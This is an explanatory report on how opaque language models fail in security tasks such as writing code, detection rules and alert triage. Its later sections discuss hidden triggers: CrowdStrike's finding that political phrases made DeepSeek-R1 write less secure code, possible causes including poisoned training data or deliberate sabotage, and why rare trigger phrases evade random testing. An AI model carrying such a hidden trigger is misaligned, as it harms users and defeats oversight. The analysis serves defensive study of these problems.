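# Interpretability and Traceability of Black-Box Language Models in Security Work

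## How language models produce text and why they are called black boxes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Security teams use such models to write code and detection rules, analyse vulnerabilities and decide which alerts a person should review. Often nobody on the team can establish why a model gave a particular answer. Research on this problem covers interpretability, which is how far a person can understand the computation behind an output, and traceability, which is how far anyone can link the output back to the model, settings, inputs and training data behind it. Both depend on how the model generates text.

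### One token at a time

Models handle text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters (often a whole word, sometimes a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary. A model's context is everything it receives when it answers: the deploying company's instructions, the user's message, any documents or tool results that other software has added, and the part of the answer generated so far. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context limit of 1,050,000 tokens.

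Suppose a programmer is writing a function that looks up a customer by name, and the code editor sends the model a file that ends in an unfinished line:

`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = `

The two obvious choices for the next token are `%s` and a quotation mark. `%s` is a placeholder, so the database receives the customer's name separately and treats it only as data. The quotation mark starts code that pastes the name directly into the command. That version works in testing, but anyone who types database commands into the name field can change what the query does. This vulnerability, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest on the web.

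To choose between them, the model first turns each token of the file into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out its central operation, self-attention. Each layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how much the second should affect the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once:

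$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vectors. This is how a safe query two hundred lines further up the file can affect the unfinished one. The numbers in the learned matrices are parameters, or weights, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The intermediate vectors are activations, and every new context produces new ones.

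After the last layer, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top candidates. For example, at $T = 1$ the placeholder might get 0.75 and the quotation mark 0.25, with nothing left for any other token. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the context and runs the whole computation again for the next one, until it draws a special stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

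The same model, given the same prompt, therefore produces the vulnerable line in one run in four. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 cuts that to one in ten. Once the quotation mark is in the context, the most likely continuation is the rest of the unsafe pattern, so a single draw largely determines whether the line is secure. Chance may be part of the reason the model wrote a particular line. Customers cannot always reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature. On Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that model requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset.

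One addition to the loop that matters for security work is the reasoning trace, intermediate text that many models now generate before the answer. The model produces the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and the trace stays in the context with the rest of the text. Customers of OpenAI's hosted models pay for these tokens but cannot see them, so they cannot inspect all the text that shaped the answer.

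The other addition is retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model runs, a search program fetches relevant documents, such as the company's secure coding standard, and places them in the context. The weights do not change. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where model outputs come from, classes this as attribution that preserves provenance, because the operator has a record of which documents went in. That seems too generous, because the record shows only that the coding standard was in the context, and the placeholder might have had the same probability of 0.75 without it.

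### What training leaves in the weights

The weights come from training, which starts with pretraining on a huge body of text. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the tokens of some passage, and the training program measures the error as $-\log p$ of the token that really came next. It then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would have reduced the error, and moves each one a tiny distance that way. In the simplest version, with $g_t$ as the direction at step $t$ and $\eta$ as the step size, the finished parameters are

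$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N)$$

The model file contains only the sum of the training updates, with no record of the individual updates or which document contributed each one. Someone couldn't recover a document's contribution by subtracting it afterwards, because each update depended on the parameter values left by all the earlier ones. The same database tutorial would therefore have had a different effect a week earlier in the training run.

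The scale makes this worse. The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training process of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as code and mathematics, and then on long documents.

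In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much data a model's weights can store by training small transformers on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model must have stored whatever it can predict about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model the paper mentions, with 8 billion parameters, could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of its roughly 7 terabytes of training text. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, but even a much higher capacity would leave most of the text unstored. Morris and colleagues found that when the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual samples and learned reusable patterns instead. Models can still store some individual passages verbatim.

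After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse ones, and they usually also apply reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes reinforcement learning as two jobs running together. A generator produces attempts at a task, and a trainer updates the parameters based on their scores. The text that shapes the weights at this stage comes from the model itself, so there is no outside document to trace. Much of the fine-tuning data has a similar problem because other models wrote it. Producing synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million hours of processor time.

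A language model's preference for placeholders could come from code on the public web, examples generated by another model, a reward for passing tests, or a mixture of these that nobody recorded.

### Two kinds of opacity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box because it is proprietary or because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Both reasons usually apply to commercial language models, and people conflate them, though they need different remedies.

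Some systems are opaque because someone has decided to withhold access to them, and a contract or a law can end this kind of opacity. For example, if an email filter consists of twenty secret rules and the vendor publishes them, the filter is no longer opaque to people who can read the rules. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, counts technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity.

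A model can be too complex to understand even when its weights and training data are public. Anyone can download Olmo 3's weights and training data, feed in the unfinished query and reproduce every multiplication that led to the placeholder, but the result is an immense list of unlabelled numbers. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, also observe that scale and complexity hide how outputs arise even in open models. Only research can reduce this kind of opacity, and so far it has done so only partly.

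Rudin advises avoiding the problem by using models simple enough to read, arguing that they are often just as accurate. The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of past crimes. It probably applies to some security tasks, such as scoring login attempts, but there is no readable model of comparable ability for writing code.

### What each level of access allows

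Researchers usually grade access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what the terms cover. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and retrieved documents of a deployed system but nothing from inside the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), grey-box access means a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities or some activations. Training data falls under white-box access in the first scheme and under a separate heading, model information, in the second, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access. A vendor's promise of grey-box access is therefore unclear unless the contract lists what is included, and it is safer to judge access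 by what the investigator actually holds.

| What the investigator holds | What it helps to find out about the database query |
|---|---|
| Text only | Does the line change when the prompt changes, and how often does the unsafe version appear? |
| Token probabilities | How close was the other token at the point where the line became unsafe? |
| Raw reasoning trace | What intermediate text came before the answer, and did it mention injection? |
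| Weights and activations | Which internal computation favoured one token over the other? |
| Training data | Did the model train on similar queries? With the weights as well: which of them pushed it towards this one? |

Having the access described in one row does not imply having the access in the others. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data may still be secret, as with Alibaba's Qwen3. The training data for the Olmo and Apertus families is public, which is why *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training stages change a model, included them. Customers of hosted models mostly have only the access in the first row. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on the newest models. According to OpenAI's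 *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company exposes the raw trace of its downloadable model gpt-oss but not of the models it hosts.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the document store, so it can look for a planted document or a malicious instruction in a prompt. It cannot test whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data, but the model's provider can. An outside regulator who has only the harmful outputs must guess at the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much lower confidence.

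### Interpretability, explanation, traceability and auditability

A system's interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the computation that produced its output. An explanation is an account of that output, usually made afterwards by a person or a program, and it can be wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches the actual computation.

A stand-in model built to explain a black box can match its outputs almost perfectly while relying on different factors, so the explanation can be wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was using race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

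Traceability is how well someone can link an output to the model, settings, inputs and training data that produced it. Auditability is how well an outsider can check claims about the system against retained evidence.

In practice, an output can be auditable and largely traceable without being explainable. If a bank has logged the exact model version, the full context, the settings and every token for the unsafe query, an auditor can confirm a year later what went in and what came out. The output can be traced to everything except the training data, but nobody at the bank or anywhere else can explain why the quotation mark had a probability of 0.25.

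A researcher who downloads Qwen3 might find a circuit, a small group of internal components that together perform one recognisable step, such as detecting that a variable came from a user and raising the probability of a placeholder. The researcher would then understand that part of the computation well. But Qwen3's training data is unpublished, so nobody outside the developer could say which code or tutorials produced the circuit. If the researcher also kept no record of the experiment, an auditor would have nothing to check.

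### Five meanings of "why"

In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) write generation as a conditional probability, $P(y \mid x, E, M, T, \theta)$. The output $y$ depends on the user's input $x$, external material $E$ such as retrieved documents, the model $M$, its training data $T$ and the parameters $\theta$ that training produced. An investigator can look for the cause of an output in any of these. The first four questions below match the paper's four kinds of origin, with $x$ and $E$ taken together. The fifth arises because a language model, unlike most software, will answer when someone asks why it produced an output.

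1. Which model ran, in which version and with which settings? A silent update may have moved the placeholder from 0.95 to 0.75.
2. Which passage of the context mattered? Perhaps an old, unsafe query elsewhere in the file tipped the balance.
3. Which training data mattered?
4. What did the model compute between receiving the file and producing the quotation mark?
5. Is the model's own account true? Asked about the line, it may reply that it was matching the style of the surrounding code, and that reply is itself generated text.

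## What security teams use generated text for, and how it fails

The importance of knowing why a model wrote something depends on how people use the text. Security-critical generation is the use of a model to write text or code that a security decision or protective system relies on. It covers application code, rules that detect attacks, verdicts on alerts, and analyses of vulnerabilities and threats. Models make mistakes in all four, and people discover some of them within minutes but may never discover others.

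### Application code

When a model writes application code, somebody has to decide whether to merge it into the product. A reviewer, a test or a scanning program may catch a flaw before the merge. If none of them does, an attacker may be the first to notice it. The unsafe customer lookup, for instance, would pass any test that uses only ordinary names.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. Semgrep reported 853 findings. The most common weakness was a regular expression that hostile input can make extremely slow. Command injection and SQL injection also appeared often, because the agents built commands and queries by joining strings.

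Scanner findings may not be real vulnerabilities, and people write insecure code too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI code using the same scanner, and the security gap is widest in Java. For one weakness, debugging code left active, the scanner reported 1,948 findings in the human samples and 17,533 in the samples from one AI model.

Estimates of how often generated code is insecure depend heavily on what researchers count. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling, who found that 45% of samples from AI models failed security tests, and Schreiber and Tippe, who reported a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. A company can't infer from either figure how much of its own code is unsafe. The paper also cites Ji and colleagues, who report that developers over-trust generated code, skip critical review and rate it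 as more secure than human-written code.

Thorough review is also hard to sustain when models produce so much output. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a public Anthropic repository in which Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. It also traces a command-injection risk that GitHub Copilot introduced into hysteria2, a project with 1,700 GitHub stars, and that a later Copilot-assisted change removed. Researchers could reconstruct that case because the project's history kept both changes. Many projects don't record which lines a model wrote, though, so an investigator who has the faulty line may still be unable to establish which model, if any, wrote it.

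### Rules that detect attacks

An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with a list of rules and raises an alert when something matches. In Snort and Suricata, two widely used systems, each rule has a header that gives the protocol, addresses and ports, followed by options that describe what to look for. A deployed rule runs unattended. If it is too broad, analysts notice quickly because false alarms fill their queue. If it is too narrow or watches the wrong port, the error is harder to notice, because the rule raises no alerts and a good rule also raises none when nobody is attacking.

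In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven systems that use language models to generate such rules. Ten had no mechanism for human feedback, and most had no dedicated syntax checker. The team then built a system that combines the common features of these designs with human review. It gives a model a description of the network, each device's known vulnerabilities and, where available, proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates an attack). Snort compiles each rule, and if that fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

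Across 27 open-weight models and six network scenarios, the system produced 2,871 candidate rules, of which 1,863 compiled. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced no valid rules. The best large models reached 85 to 87% in one scenario, but they needed the error messages to do so. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of them on syntax, yet only about 22% of its rules were valid on the first attempt.

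Valid syntax was a poor indicator of a rule's quality. The team invited 137 people to judge rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, and ten experts completed the study. They judged 37.5% of the rules correct and deployable. In more than 70% of their answers, they said they would not deploy the rule as it stood, and they rated the effort of fixing a rule at an average of 4.25 on a five-point scale. The researchers had already filtered out hallucinated rules and bad explanations, so the deployable share of the raw output was probably lower. But these models are well behind today's best, which might do better.

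One expert noticed a rule that detected SMB, the protocol for Windows file sharing, while its message said it had found an SSH brute-force attack, which is an attempt to guess a remote-login password. An invented rule with that fault could look like this:

`alert tcp any any -> $HOME_NET 445 (msg:"SSH brute force attempt"; content:"|FF|SMB"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)`

The rule is valid Snort, but it would also fire on ordinary traffic in an older version of SMB and lead the analyst to investigate password guessing that never happened. Several experts complained about rules this unspecific, which match a short sequence of bytes without checking where it appears or what surrounds it.

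Human review did not catch everything either. In the smallest network, 70% of participants found a fault in a rule, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. In the final, more complex scenario, 60% approved the rule, with a confidence of 3.3. The later rule may have been better, but the four participants with at least three years' experience gave negative verdicts on 11 of 16 questions, across small and large networks, which suggests that some of the others were approving rules they couldn't fully check. Most participants nevertheless thought the human reviewer would be responsible if an approved rule missed an attack.

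The paper's abstract reports "logic hallucinations in 12% of cases". The closest number in the body is 12.91%, which counts only two easily detected faults: an IP address that matches nothing in the supplied context, and a reference to a vulnerability or exploit unconnected with those supplied. The SSH rule above has neither fault, so it would count as clean. The 12% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often the logic was wrong.

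Most of these faults were unrelated IP addresses. Di Filippo and colleagues suspect that the models memorised published Snort rules during training and reused their addresses. They also mention that the models may have copied example addresses from the exploit code. The rate rose from 2.81% without exploit code to 12.91% with it. This fits copying fairly well, since adding exploit code changes the prompt but not the training data. But memorisation could also explain the increase, because exploit code pushes a model towards more specific rules, which have more room for memorised details. Searching the exploit code for each stray address would be an easy first test. The team can remove any addresses it finds there from the prompt, but this won't help with addresses the model memorised.

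The gap between syntax and usefulness also matters when interpreting results for Sigma, a vendor-neutral format for rules that search a company's logs. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, which turns a written threat report into a set of Sigma rules. It extracts the steps of the attack, fills gaps from public databases of vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and uses the most similar rule in a repository of more than 3,600 as a template. One model drafts the new rule, another scores it, and the first revises it until it scores at least 8 out of 10.

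With cloud-hosted models, all the rules from five reports on the hacking group APT41 were valid, compared with about 86% without the scoring model. A rule counts as valid here if it converts into a working log query and, by the paper's stricter definition, detects at least one relevant malicious event. The team also measured how many of a report's indicators and techniques the rules covered, and how closely the rules resembled the report's text. None of these measures counts false alarms, and a rule that fired on every login could score well on all of them if the report mentioned a stolen password. The team left tests on live alert streams to future work, so the 100% is comparable with the intrusion study's syntax results, not with its 37.5%.

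In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) counted false alarms from rules that flag malicious email. They work for Sublime Security and were testing the company's rule-writing agent, ADÉ. They removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's knowledge base, gave the agent a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked for a new rule. They ran the human-written and generated rules on about 45,000 emails submitted over 14 days.

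The agent's rules were narrower. Over the eleven pairs in the results, the human rules made 3,345 correct detections and 66 false ones, while the agent's made 740 and 16. About 98% of detections were correct in both cases. Bertiger and colleagues emphasise that the agent had many fewer known false positives, but this is mainly because its rules flagged fewer messages. Its rule for one type of business email fraud caught 35 messages, while the human rule caught 1,557. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the people who wrote the original rules had a large collection of attacks to work from and the agent had one email.

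The scoring formula hides this difference. It averages two figures, the share of a rule's hits that are malicious and the share that are both malicious and found by no other rule. On fake voicemail messages, the agent's rule scored 0.917 with six correct detections, while the human rule scored 0.826 with 304. Bertiger and colleagues left missed attacks out of the formula because security teams can rarely count them.

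### Verdicts on alerts

Alerts from all these systems go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation for attacks. The first step is triage, in which someone closes each alert or escalates it for closer investigation. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team can receive thousands of alerts a day and typically has one to five minutes to handle each. This volume and time pressure make triage an obvious job to give to a model.

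*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models investigate security alerts. Its benchmark replays four days of recorded logs that include a multi-stage attack. The model receives a single alert and has to decide what else to look up before reaching a verdict. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and the rest from harmless activity.

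The team tested five common workflows with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025). In the simplest, the model ran up to three searches and gave a verdict. The others had it search step by step, take a majority vote over three investigations, review its own verdict, or write and answer checking questions. The simplest workflow did best, but it still wrongly closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The workflow with checking questions wrongly closed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens as the simplest.

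Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations to find out what had gone wrong. One problem was that the models tended to treat an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened, when a search can also come back empty because the model looked for the wrong thing. The step-by-step version closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. This mistake may not explain the whole gap, because some alerts may be harder in ways that cause both empty searches and wrong verdicts.

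Self-review made the verdicts worse. When the model reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 and turned 79 correct ones into errors. With checking questions, it corrected 25 and turned 132 correct ones into errors. In most self-review cases, the model had retrieved nothing new and only reinterpreted what it already had. The models also did no extra checking before closing an alert. In four of the five approaches, they ran fewer successful searches before closing alerts than before escalating them.

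The researchers designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. One component investigates and reaches a verdict. A second checks the verdict and evidence for contradictions and gaps, without seeing the first component's reasoning. A third makes the final decision, and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other approaches. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigating component alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, and the later stages mostly removed false alarms. Better investigation therefore seems to explain the drop in missed attacks more than the debate between components does.

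The 3.1% also comes from a rather easy set of attacks. According to the paper's breakdown, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and none of the harmless alerts did. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA did, with no false alarms. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains extra permissions. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it missed only one of 20, but that is a small sample. The breakdown makes the five original approaches look worse, since they missed at least two-fifths of attacks that a crude filter would mostly have caught.

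*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. A model closed about 90% of false alarms, which would save analysts much work, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it was given showed an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue.

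### Why closing the wrong alert is worse

When a model escalates a harmless alert, an analyst finds the mistake within a few minutes of opening it. A mistake is harder to catch when the model closes an alert about a real attack, because analysts work from the queue of open alerts and have no reason to look at the closed one again. The attacker carries on, and the team may learn of the error only when it discovers the intrusion some other way, perhaps months later.

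This also misleads the team about the model's performance. The team can count the escalated alerts that turned out to be harmless, but not the attacks among the closed ones, so a model that closes too many alerts looks efficient. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, the majority-vote approach sent the fewest alerts to analysts but closed 54.2% of the alerts that came from the attack.

One way round this is to treat missed threats as unacceptable from the start. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used past alerts from a large company's operations centre to refine a model's written instructions, and accepted only a version that missed no threats in those alerts. On later alerts, it missed no threats in three of four scenarios but caught only 80.7% of them in the fourth. The labels were the analysts' past decisions, so if an analyst had wrongly dismissed a threat, the model would be marked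 correct for dismissing it too.

Chen and colleagues therefore also include sampled checks of closed alerts after deployment, with a new round of refinement whenever a check finds a missed threat. Sampling is necessary, but it is a slow way to find rare errors. AIDA closed about 1,017 alerts, seven of them from the attack. An analyst rechecking 50 of them at random would have roughly a 30% chance of drawing at least one of the seven, and would then have to recognise it.

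When a check does find one, the team needs to know what the model looked at. Zhao and colleagues point out that a verdict alone gives an auditor nothing to examine, so they train models to give three to five short reasons with each verdict. Those reasons could help, but a log of every search and its result would probably help more, because models often misread empty searches.

### Written analyses

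Teams also use models to summarise threat reports and explain vulnerabilities, and they use the output to decide what to patch first or which signs of intrusion to look for. No compiler checks this text for errors, so a reader has to know the subject already or go back to the source to catch one, and busy teams ask for summaries to avoid that work.

There is less evidence on how often these texts are wrong. Di Filippo and colleagues asked their experts how much the model's explanations helped them understand the rules, and the average ratings were between 3.0 and 3.1 out of 5. A clear but incorrect explanation could still score well, because the ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy.

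AutoSigma shows how an analysis can go beyond its source. Its rules covered techniques that a separate mapping tool had not found in the threat reports. The paper gives a total of 91 such techniques across the five APT41 reports, but its report-by-report counts add up to 39 with one cloud-hosted model and 37 with the other. Even on the lower counts, more than a third of the techniques in the rules were additions. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues present this as a strength, because a report may leave out steps that the databases can supply. That may be right for a team writing rules, but a team trying to establish what APT41 did needs to know whether an investigator observed a technique or the software inferred it. The same uncertainty arises when a model answers questions about a vulnerability from retrieved documents.

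A mistaken analysis can also lead to a detection rule for the wrong activity, and the only sign of the error may be a missing alert.

| Output | How soon an error shows itself | What an investigator would need afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Before merging, if a reviewer or scanner catches it; otherwise when someone finds or exploits the flaw | The change history, a record of which lines a model wrote, the model version and the context it received |
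| Detection rule that is too broad | Soon after deployment, through false alarms | The rule, the alerts it raised and the material in the prompt |
| Detection rule that misses attacks | Possibly never, unless someone tests it on attack data or discovers the intrusion another way | The rule, the material in the prompt, and stored traffic, logs or emails to run it on |
| Harmless alert that the model escalated | Usually when an analyst opens it | The alert and the evidence the model retrieved |
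| Attack alert that the model closed | Possibly never, unless a sampled check picks it or the intrusion surfaces elsewhere | The alert, every search with its result (including the empty ones), and the original logs from that time |
| Written analysis | When a reader checks the source, or after a decision based on it goes wrong | The source documents as they stood then, the full context, and a link from each claim to its source |

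## What tests from outside the model can show

Mistakes in generated code and wrongly closed alerts can stay hidden until someone looks for them. A team that can only send prompts can look for them with a behavioural test, which compares a model's outputs when one feature of the input changes. For the customer lookup, one prompt might ask for the function and the other for the same function "for a hospital". The same prompt can produce different code on each run, so the team runs both prompts many times and counts the vulnerable answers. If $p_0$ is the share of vulnerable answers without the extra words and $p_1$ is the share with them, the estimated effect of the words is $p_1 - p_0$.

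If two prompts are identical except for some added words, and the model's outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the added words caused the difference. Tests from outside the model often can't show why the words had that effect.

### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They told the model to act as a helpful coding assistant and added phrases unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a healthcare provider" or "based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times under each of 121 configurations of these phrases, which gave 30,250 responses per model. A second language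 model scored the security of each response from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's own app cannot explain the results.

With no added phrase, 19% of responses were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the phrase mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". That relative figure is easy to mistake for the share of code that was vulnerable. A developer who made 100 requests with the Tibet phrase would get about 27 vulnerable answers instead of 19.

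CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. But it gives a vulnerability rate for only one of the configurations with added words, 27.2%. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most extreme results, and assumes that the other prompts about Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong did less harm.

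### How much the numbers can support

The published figures allow a rough calculation, which is not CrowdStrike's own and treats every response as an independent draw. Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

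and the 95% confidence interval is 8.2 ± 7.4 points, or roughly 1 to 16. On its own, this comparison is moderate evidence that the effect exists and poor evidence of its size.

But CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons with the baseline. Even if none of the phrases had an effect, about six comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, three of them as increases. There would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one configuration was 8.2 points or more above the baseline. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require a gap of about 13 points for significance. CrowdStrike calls several deviations statistically significant but doesn't name its test or mention a correction.

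Pooling responses across contexts would make the estimate much more precise. The total of 121 configurations fits a design in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 other contexts (including none) each appeared with nine geopolitical options (again including none). If that was the design, Tibet appeared in 12 configurations, with 3,000 responses. Comparing these with the 3,000 responses from the same contexts without a geopolitical phrase would measure Tibet's average effect to within about two percentage points. It would also show whether the effect was general or limited to industrial control systems.

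Comparing the prompts task by task would also help, because some tasks tend to produce mistakes whatever the prompt. Suppose 40 of the tasks have a vulnerability rate of 5% and ten have a rate of 75%, which averages to 19%, and the Tibet wording adds 8.2 points to every task. The interval then narrows to about 3 to 14 points. That interval applies only to these 50 tasks. To draw conclusions about coding in general, an analyst would have to use 50 task-level differences instead of 250 responses, and new tasks would help more than extra runs.

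The scoring adds uncertainty. Checked against a human's scores for 85 randomly chosen responses, the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy (77 of 85). With so small a sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on safe and vulnerable code, whatever the prompt, its errors make the measured gap smaller than the real one, which is nearer 10 points. A more serious problem would be if the judge reacted to the word "Tibet" itself, perhaps because the code repeats the client's location in a comment. Removing such names before scoring would prevent this.

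The broad claim looks stronger than the headline number. If the significant results cluster around subjects that are sensitive in China, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, which would scatter them across the list. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied, so some of these words certainly affect its output. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for Uyghurs and found severe vulnerabilities every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

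### Possible causes

CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to establish the cause. It thinks the model is unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code. It conjectures that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training for compliance may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and CrowdStrike suggests that this affected the code the model wrote.

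Several other explanations fit the published results.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Chance and selective reporting | The gap shrinks when someone repeats the Tibet configuration on new tasks |
| A biased judge | The gap shrinks when the judge can't see the names |
| The industrial setting, not Tibet | "For an industrial control system" alone gives a similar rate |
| Unfamiliar prompts lower quality | Bhutan or Greenland has the same effect as Tibet |
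| Spillover from training to refuse | The code is also more often broken or incomplete, and a version from before the refusal training shows no gap |
| Emergent misalignment | The words also trigger bad behaviour outside coding, and the gap appears only after political training |
| Deliberate sabotage | Training examples pair these words with insecure code |

Anyone with enough computing power could test the first four from outside. The fourth is hard to assess at present because the only politically neutral location on CrowdStrike's list is the USA, which is a familiar place. Testing the last three requires earlier versions of the model, records of its training or the training data. Even with the data, it is difficult to trace a behaviour back to particular examples.

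Two details in the study offer limited evidence about the cause. In one answer for a Tibetan financial institution, the model wrote secret values directly into the code and handled user data insecurely, but the code was not valid PHP. This failure looks more like a general loss of quality than careful sabotage. CrowdStrike also found the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on R1's responses. The tendency may therefore have passed from R1 to the smaller model through generated text, but checking this would require running the same test on the existing model as it was before that training.

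### What a clean result rules out

A test that finds no failures can also be informative. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

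If a model passes 300 tests with no failures, its failure rate is probably below about 1%, or below about 0.1% if it passes 3,000. An analyst who rechecks 50 closed alerts and finds no attacks can only conclude that attacks make up less than about 6% of all closed alerts.

The tests have to be independent, and repeating one prompt does not give independent evidence about other prompts. Running fifty tasks five times each without a failure would bound the failure rate at about 1.2% for those tasks, but only at about 6% for the wider set they came from.

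More importantly, the bound covers only inputs like those tested. If none of the 3,000 test prompts mentions Tibet, the test provides very little evidence about how the model responds to prompts that do. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that makes the model write unsafe queries. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time. CrowdStrike found its pattern because its researchers guessed which words to try. It advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on generic benchmarks.

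### Backdoors that tests cannot find

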